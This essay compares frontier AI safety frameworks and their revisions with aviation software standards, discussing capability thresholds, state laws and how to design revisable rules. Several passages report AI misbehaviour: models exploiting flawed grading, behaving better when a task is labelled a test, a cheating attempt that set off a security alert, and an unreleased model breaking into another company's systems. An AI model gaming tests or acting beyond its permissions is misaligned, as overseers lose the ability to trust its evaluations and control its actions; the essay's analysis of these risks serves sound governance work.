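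Anthropic loosened one threshold at the same time. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, this ability only prompted more testing and preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the level it first chose did not warrant the stricter standard. The company also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

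Version 2.0 moved from prescriptive rules towards goal-based ones, as some members of the DO-178C committee had wanted to. But the company's own leaders judge whether the argument is good enough, with some advice from outside experts.

The February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

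Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither situation looks likely at present. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it would be hard to show that no competitor is close.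 The second situation doesn't arise if even one competitor with a highly capable model lacks strong safety measures.

The rewrite also added duties for Anthropic, which must now publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge significant risks from its models even if competitors' models pose similar ones. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

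### When is AI doubling the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's capability threshold for AI research shows how hard such limits are to define. In March 2025, the company split it into two, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

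Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold. This loosened the policy less than it appears from the timing alone, which suggests a company removing a limit just before reaching it. Crossing the threshold would mainly have required a written case about the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic was already publishing similar reports for its new models, and version 3.0 made risk reports routine.

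Under the current policy, a company-wide speed-up counts if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and if further acceleration looks likely. The policy illustrates this with a year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple. Together they produce a ninefold gain:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

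The threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year, because two normal years would produce that much. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to reach it, since progress also depends on computing power.

In July 2026, Anthropic added that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools made up the difference. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. The change fits that purpose, but it lets a company become very dependent on AI to do its research without meeting the threshold.

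The change took effect on 8 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would be a 76-fold gain, below the threshold of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

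On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This is evidence that the company does not always adjust its rules to avoid triggering them. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and closer checks on models' behaviour, but it does not require the company to stop. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

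### OpenAI's cyber threshold

Under its first framework, OpenAI rated models from Low to Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was High or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and kept only the top two levels and three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reported that a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify for tracking. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for showing that safeguards reduce them enough.

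For cybersecurity, the 2025 framework defines the two levels roughly as follows:

- **High:** the model removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Critical:** the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

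Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. But OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models. If a model reached Critical, the framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had done so.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, criticised the definitions of both the High and Critical thresholds in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The High threshold seemed vague to him, and he thought AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automated their work. The Critical threshold seemed to him extremely high.

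In 2025, OpenAI's models approached the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. In August, GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden data. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach that level.

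On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

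Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI had rated its earlier systems High and that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. In August, OpenAI said only that preliminary tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

### Google DeepMind adds to its scheme

Google DeepMind has kept the basic structure of its safety framework since 2024. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and plans safeguards for each. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the original risk areas as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals that its goals differ from those its developers intended.

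Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it sharpened the threshold definitions in version 3.0 of its framework to single out the threats that need the strictest treatment. Narrower definitions could also let some dangerous abilities fall below the thresholds. In April 2026, the company added another type of threshold, the tracked capability level, to some areas, which may help catch those abilities.

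*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, judged the update an improvement overall, mainly because of its new levels and stricter security standard. It found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement. Google DeepMind has therefore avoided a disruptive rewrite, but as of eight months ago it still had little outside accountability.

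### Correcting a guess or lowering the bar

Anthropic drew its sharpest criticism before the 2026 rewrite for a footnote that narrowed a security requirement. The requirement was part of ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic planned for its next level of risk. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, objected that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

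Anthropic explained the change by saying that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without effective safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen if someone bypassed the safeguards than if an employee stole the model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the analysis or the deadline had prompted the change.

Stein-Perlman made a different objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought the new framework was clearly better than the previous version but not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards did not specify how much assurance would be enough. A company can keep such a rule unchanged for years and still decide each time what the rule requires.

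Developers reply that they had to guess at the early thresholds and tests. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and says that evaluation science is too immature to set precise buffers. Its experience supports this. The original threshold for self-copying models would have required strict safeguards for an ability the company later considered less dangerous, and preset tests would have gone out of date.

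But that reply does not explain the changes made because of competition. In February 2026, Anthropic said that pausing unilaterally might not make the world safer, not that it had overestimated the danger of advanced models. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These may be good reasons, but both companies already had competitors in 2023. They corrected an overconfident promise, and people who had relied on it lost some of the protection they thought they had.

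GovAI, a research organisation, accepts part of the developers' case. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set the capability thresholds, so a developer can still loosen one if it explains why.

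OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic also covers legal requirements separately where they differ from its own policy. California's rules on changing a framework may therefore not apply to every promise in the better-known documents. A company could drop a voluntary commitment without giving the state a justification, unless the change also affected its legal framework.

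New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The version agreed at signing was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think one has become inadequate. When they change a framework, they must record how and why, and send the updated text to the Commission's AI Office. They also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, although they write the criteria themselves.

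The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress can override state laws, though an executive order cannot repeal them. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have displaced so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing. The bill was only a proposal, and at the end of November Amodei was outlining what federal legislation should contain.

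### A delay outside the framework

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model.) The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

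Anthropic did this without revising its policy. Version 3.4 had been in force since July, and since April the policy had stated explicitly that the company could pause even when no rule required it to. The announcement cited a "higher standard of alignment and security" for the next generation of models, but the passage gives no threshold or test for deciding when the company has met that standard.

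The delay shows that a company can be stricter than its written rules. How much it improved safety is less clear. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race, but his remark is about the setback to Anthropic rather than the gain in safety.

When Anthropic announced an earlier slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Pretraining could resume the same month.

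## Which arguments for extending or rewriting hold for AI?

The usual arguments for extending or rewriting a standard come from industries whose products change slowly and have known uses. Some of the premises behind these arguments don't hold for AI.

### Arguments for extending

The most familiar argument for extending standards is that existing rules contain lessons from accidents and long use. A committee that starts again may lose some of these lessons because nobody recorded the reason for a rule, so it should keep the old text wherever it can.

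That is a good reason to be careful with DO-178C, but few lessons have had time to accumulate in AI standards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most AI risk standards address narrow AI and predate general-purpose models. NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the first frontier safety framework all date from 2023. Most of the tested knowledge is in older fields, such as hazard analysis for aircraft and chemical plants. AI committees therefore have good reason to borrow from those fields, but much less reason to preserve what they wrote in 2023.

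A second argument for extending a standard is that it is cheaper than rewriting, which forces assessors to retrain and puts existing approvals in doubt. This is true for AI inside aircraft or trains, but mostly false for general-purpose models, because few assessors exist yet and an approval loses its value when the developer replaces the model a few months later. Continuity has another benefit, though, because a developer that changes its tests with every model can't tell whether the new one is safer than the last.

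The argument from ignorance is harder to dismiss. People need to agree on what evidence would show that a system is safe before they can write a good replacement, and for AI they don't, so they should add to existing standards until they do. But people writing an addition also need to know what evidence is enough, as the railway committee found when it drafted an AI amendment with no new technical requirements. Defenders of extension can fairly reply that a bad addition is easier to withdraw than a bad rewrite, which supports small, reversible changes.

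It doesn't support keeping an assumption that has already failed. If a committee knows an assumption is false but doesn't know what to replace it with, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses, as EASA does. Ignorance also isn't always the obstacle. Ziosi and colleagues list seven open problems in setting the scope and objectives of AI risk management. They class four as failures to put agreed ideas into practice, three as a poor fit with established risk management, and none as a lack of scientific consensus.

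The final argument for extending is that AI changes quickly and additions take less time than rewrites, so they leave people unprotected for a shorter period. But additions are not reliably faster. The committee that wrote DO-178B replaced the standard's structure in about three years, while its successor committee took seven years to produce a revision that kept the structure. Anthropic replaced the central promise of its policy in a single revision. How long a revision takes seems to depend more on how many parties have to agree than on how much it changes.

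### Arguments for rewriting

Adding to a standard leaves its core in force. If a new technology has made one of the core's assumptions false, the addition relies on the same false assumption, so the committee has to rewrite the core. This is the strongest argument for rewriting AI standards, because general-purpose models make several of those assumptions false at once.

Traditional risk management starts from a product's intended use and then estimates how likely and severe each harm would be, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Developers also rarely estimate likelihood. METR found in 2024 that every frontier safety framework it studied used capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability mainly shows that harm is possible, and the actual risk also depends on outside factors, such as who wants to misuse the model.

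A third assumption is that the baseline stays fixed. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a baseline, often an earlier model or a competitor's. If a rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk can more than double after eight releases (1.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.1), even though every model passed.

One argument for extension is that an addition can replace an assumption for just one part of a system, as aviation's draft machine-learning standard does inside the machine learning constituent. This works because engineers can draw a boundary around the network and specify its inputs and outputs. An office agent that can read any file and send any email has no such boundary until someone sets one through its permissions.

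Another argument for rewriting is that separate standards can miss risks that arise when parts are combined, as the network and braking teams did in the pedestrian example, and that a single new standard would force someone to examine the combination. AI standards do have this gap. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list what an AI product depends on, or who is responsible where its parts meet. But it is doubtful that a single standard would close the gap, because the model's developer and the company using the model would still be separate companies with different information. Somebody has to be answerable for the whole system, and lawmakers can arrange that by either adding to existing standards or rewriting them.

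Critics of extension also argue that a committee should occasionally start afresh, because every added document makes the rules harder to read as a whole, which hides gaps. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) suggests a remedy that takes less work. It argues that aviation's structural requirements can carry over to the documents that govern AI systems, though not to the systems themselves, since a document is fixed once written. For example, a reviewer could check that every capability threshold in a safety framework leads to a test, a safeguard and a named decision-maker. OpenAI's 2025 framework would have failed that check, because the company had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical models. However, the check would not reveal a false assumption, and the paper leaves independent validation of its method to future work.

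The last argument is that only a rewrite can overcome the influence of companies that already comply with a standard, because they want to keep it and have seats on the committees that revise it. This describes aviation software fairly well, but not frontier AI, where Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own frameworks and made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. Incumbents can shape a rewrite as easily as they can block one, particularly when they alone write it.

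### Khlaaf's case for established safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, thinks AI developers have abandoned useful knowledge by giving old terms new meanings. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) begins with the word "safety", which AI researchers often use to mean alignment, or making a system pursue the goals people intend. Safety engineers consider alignment only a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. For example, a delivery robot that follows its owner's instruction to hurry may run over a pedestrian. Safety work therefore has to look for harm from doing the intended job as well as harm from failing to do it.

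Khlaaf's main proposal is to assess an AI system for a defined use under defined conditions. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. Likewise, Khlaaf would have developers describe the application, users, data and surrounding equipment before they assess risk, and assess each intended use of a general-purpose model separately. Otherwise there are too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate.

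In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and West (2025) call the change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". One of their examples is the safety case, which engineers use to show that a system meets an existing limit on risk. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to set a target. Currently, the people who profit from a system also choose the standard it has to meet. Khlaaf and West want elected representatives, courts and civil society to decide how much risk is acceptable, with engineers limited to measuring it.

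Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* about the safety cases researchers have drafted for frontier AI. Most of those drafts argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep updating it until they retire the product. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence.

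This supports extending existing standards only in part, because Khlaaf acknowledges that some existing methods do not transfer to AI. Methods for predicting when hardware will wear out do not suit software, and suit AI even less. Many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as formal proof and comprehensive testing, either do not work for machine learning models or have no equivalent for them yet. Engineers also cannot quantify many of the new failures, which makes it hard to say how much risk is tolerable. They can still define the use, look for hazards, set a limit and gather evidence on whether the system meets it, but a committee could keep that whole process and still have to rewrite most of its technical requirements.

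The position also has a weakness that has grown since 2025. Khlaaf and West treated dangerous capabilities as largely speculative, and argued that tests for them could not replace assessing a particular use. But a thief or an attacker doesn't stay within the use the developer defined, and in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. Developers need capability tests for such cases. Khlaaf's criticism remains convincing when a company cites those tests as evidence that its model is safe for a hospital or a power station.

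### Where the comparison with aviation stops

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation, independent checks, clear human accountability and stricter rules for more dangerous systems should carry over from aviation software to AI. They also identify three differences: AI may gain abilities that nobody foresaw, it can be dangerous while still in development, and people may use it unpredictably. They favour combining methods from several industries, according to the kind of harm, rather than adopting one industry's entire system.

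Some of these differences are matters of degree. Aircraft can crash on test flights too, but the manufacturer decides when to take off and knows roughly who would be in danger. An AI model that writes and runs code during a test may reach computers outside it. In one misconfigured test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model's attempt to cheat set off a security alert but did no damage.

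Deliberate misuse is a deeper difference. DO-178C is mainly about mistakes, but attackers look for a system's weak points, so the failure rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to the risk from attackers. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets a chat model to give instructions for a weapon. A user who phrases a request at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. An attacker who automates a million independent attempts has a 63% chance, and can then share the successful phrasing with others.

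Levy and Perl want to carry over aviation's use of numerical targets, but only for failures not caused by an attacker. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the conditions under which it applies. The developer would then sample the system's behaviour to show that its failure probability is below that limit. Separating the two steps has the advantage of stopping developers from choosing their own limit, which Khlaaf and West also want to prevent.

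The difficulty is in measuring such small rates. Levy and Perl's example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion. If a developer runs independent trials and sees no failures at all, the number of trials it needs for 99% confidence is:

ln(100) ÷ 10<sup>−9</sup> ≈ 4.6 billion

A fast computer could process that many images, if someone could supply images that represented real driving. But Levy and Perl propose a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which makes fewer assumptions and needs far more data:

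ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>

At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The example also sets its limit per hour of driving but measures errors per image, and the two rates are not interchangeable. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so one error in a billion images means an error about every 9,000 hours, though one wrong image might not cause a crash.

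Levy and Perl report that their sampling method came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks. That is useful for finding out whether a model fails 5% of the time, but it is not precise enough to confirm a limit of one in a billion. The method also assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve under small random changes to the input. For language models, this assumption often fails when the changes are typing errors.

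Testing cannot confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for aviation software either, so aviation relies on its development process. A regulator who copied the figure without requiring an equivalent process would be setting a standard that nobody can check directly.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a jet engine on a test stand, some AI models now behave better because they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) described giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

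These figures come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But peralice's other results are consistent with them. On a benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often. Someone who saw only the benchmark might conclude that the newer model was three times as honest.

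Anthropic has measured a related tendency in Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable's companion model. It looked for transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of such transcripts was 43%, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, outsiders cannot correct the test results for the model's awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

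Models are released so quickly that such findings soon go out of date. Four days before the Fable 5.2 results, peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. No standards committee could have extended or rewritten its standard in that time.

This weakens any safety case that relies mainly on testing a finished model, the kind Feakins and colleagues criticise. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. If audits become less trustworthy, developers will have to rely more on monitoring and investigation, which both start after the model is in use.

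### Counting the requirements that fail

A committee can estimate how much of its standard a new capability undermines by listing the assumptions behind its requirements, deciding which ones the capability makes false, and counting the requirements that depend on each false assumption. If a false assumption supports only a few requirements, a supplement can replace them, but if it supports most of the requirements, the committee should rewrite the core.

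The method gives sensible results for aviation. A neural network could fit under DO-178C at level D because no objective at that level depends on detailed requirements. Many objectives at higher levels do depend on them, which supports writing a separate standard.

For AI, take an invented standard for companies that sell access to a chat model. It has 20 requirements:

- 8 tests before release, such as a test of whether the model helps people make weapons
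- 5 protections during use, such as screening customers' messages
- 3 release decisions, such as a senior manager's approval based on the test results
- 4 general duties, such as protecting the weights from theft and reporting incidents

Three assumptions support most of these requirements:

| Assumption | Requirements that depend on it | Stronger chat model | Agent with accounts and tools | Model used only in its developer's research |
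|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces text, and a person decides what to do with it | 13 (tests, protections) | True | False | False if it runs experiments itself |
| The danger starts when customers get access | 16 (tests, protections, release decisions) | Mostly true | Mostly true | False |
| The model behaves the same way in tests as in use | 11 (tests, release decisions) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

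**A stronger chat model** normally calls for an extension. Customers use it as they used the old one, so the committee can add harder tests and stricter screening. But someone should check for every new model that it behaves the same in tests as in use. If it doesn't, 11 of the 20 requirements lose their basis, even though users see the same product. The developer could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. If the results differ much, harder tests of the same kind will not help, and the committee will have to rewrite the release decisions around other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in a limited trial with real users.

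**An agent with access to accounts and tools** makes the assumption about text false, which affects 13 requirements. The tests examine the model's answers, but an agent can write a polite answer while deleting the wrong files. Screening customers' messages misses instructions an attacker hid on a web page the agent reads. A warning to the user comes too late if the agent has already made a payment.

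The committee should rewrite those 13 requirements around actions: which accounts the agent can reach, what it may do without approval, and how someone can stop it or undo the result. The three release decisions and four general duties can stay, as long as the decisions draw on the new tests. The EU AI Act has a similar problem with agents, since its high-risk duties depend on a purpose that somebody chose in advance.

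The answer also depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read a calendar is close to a chat model, but one that can pay invoices is not, even if both use the same model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats tools, permissions and operating environments as part of what puts a system at the frontier. A committee should therefore repeat the count when companies release new models or give agents new permissions.

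**A model used only inside its developer's research** never reaches customers, so nothing triggers the tests, the protections or the release decisions. On paper, 16 of the 20 requirements stop working. The committee could restore the 8 tests and 3 decisions by replacing "before release" with "before anyone uses the model, inside or outside the company". This adds little text, but it is a rewrite because it replaces an assumption on which most of the standard depends.

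The five protections need more work, because screening customers' messages doesn't restrain a model that edits the training code for its successor. If the model also runs experiments, it is an agent, and the committee has to rewrite the tests too. Developers have begun to address internal use separately. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on it.

As the research model shows, the count measures how much of a standard stops working, which can differ from the effort needed to repair it. It also counts every requirement equally, so a committee could lower it by merging several requirements into one. A false assumption behind a single requirement may justify a rewrite if that requirement is the only thing preventing a catastrophe.

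The count also misses any risk that the standard never covered, because it starts from existing requirements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a 2025 paper by specialists who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, lists addressing the wrong risks as one of three main ways AI assurance can fail, along with inadequate techniques and poor communication. A committee therefore needs to look for new hazards before it starts the count.

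## How can a standard be designed so that it can be revised in time?

A committee that knows which requirements have stopped working still needs time to replace them. DO-178C was published seven years after its committee was approved, and AI changes much faster than aviation software did.

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate:

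one year: 12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 10 times

two years: 24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, or about 100 times

Suppose a committee is writing a rule that a person must check an AI agent's work after every task, and it has one-hour tasks in mind. If the committee takes a year, agents may be doing ten-hour tasks when the rule comes out. If it takes two years, they may be doing 100-hour tasks, which is two and a half weeks of full-time work for a person. Checking work under the same rule would then be a very different job.

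By this arithmetic, a one-hour horizon would grow to more than a thousand years over the seven years DO-178C took, too long for anyone to build a task to test it. The calculation illustrates the gap in pace and is not a forecast.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% would put a year's growth at between 8 and 13 times. It is harder to know what the growth means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A committee therefore cannot tell from the trend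 when a particular assumption will fail, so it needs ways to notice the failure and respond quickly.

### Stable goals and replaceable methods

Putting the parts of a standard that go out of date quickly in a separate document can save time, because people can change them without reopening the rest. US air pollution law, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits that protect people's health, but leaves the agency to decide what to measure. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes how the limit on airborne particles changed. The EPA first measured all suspended particles, because the early concern was visible black smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and later set a limit for those under 2.5 micrometres, while keeping the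 same goal of protecting health.

An AI standard could separate a dangerous ability from the test for it in the same way. A rule about models that can break into well-defended networks could last for years, but one that applies to models scoring above 50% on a particular set of exercises might be outdated within a year. OpenAI's models nearly tripled their score on one such set in three months.

Even a goal can contain an assumption nobody noticed. The DO-178C committee tried to keep its objectives independent of technology, yet a neural network can meet the structural coverage objective with a single test. The even more general Abstraction Layer criteria are based on the assumption that people refine requirements into code. Someone also has to use the power to change the methods. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computation threshold by delegated act, for example, but had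 not done so by late July 2026.

### Triggers for looking again

A revision trigger is an event, date or failed assumption that obliges someone to re-examine a rule or an approval. Aviation has such triggers for software tools, including programs that prove properties of flight code. A company that has qualified a tool for one project usually wants to reuse it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, by the independent researcher Christo Zietsman, summarises the three cases of reuse that DO-330 distinguishes. The last column below adds a comparable change to an AI office agent.

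| What has changed? | Must the company requalify the tool? | Comparable change to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the version, qualification level, records, requirements and operating environment are the same | No | None: same model, permissions and work |
| Only the operating environment | No, if the company shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply | The same agent moves to a new email system |
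| The tool itself | Yes, but an impact analysis can show which earlier evidence still holds | The developer replaces the underlying model |

The deciding factor is whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and the certification objectives it supports, not the size of the change. A one-line edit to a proof tool's arithmetic could break that link, while a complete redesign of its menus might leave it intact.

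After a change, the company has to show that its old evidence still holds. If it can't, the evidence no longer counts, even if nobody has found a fault. This gives the work to the people who know most about the change, and it prevents an understaffed regulator from extending an approval simply by failing to object. With most AI products, by contrast, people assume an earlier safety assessment still applies until something goes wrong.

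Assumptions can fail even when the product stays the same. Zietsman's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers can prove that its neural network matches a table of approved advice for every possible input. But the table assumes perfect sensors and an approaching aircraft that cooperates. If the sensors are poor, the network may still match the table exactly, but that no longer shows that the advice is safe.

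An AI committee could attach a review trigger to each main assumption in a standard. For example, if a standard assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in use, the committee could require a review whenever a model cheats much less often on tasks labelled as tests than on tasks without that label. Someone would have to keep making that comparison. Zietsman acknowledges that assumption-based triggers are less mature than those based on dates or events, because there are no agreed methods for monitoring assumptions or deciding when one has failed.

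Triggers also miss changes that look irrelevant. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new function that depended on the angle-of-attack sensor, but did not change the sensor itself. A similar problem arises when somebody publishes a way around an AI model's safeguards. The model becomes more dangerous even though neither it nor the customer's computers have changed, and none of DO-330's three cases clearly covers that.

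### Changes approved in advance

Full requalification suits tools that rarely change. For software that a company improves every few months, it could require almost continuous applications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application. The agency reviews both together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

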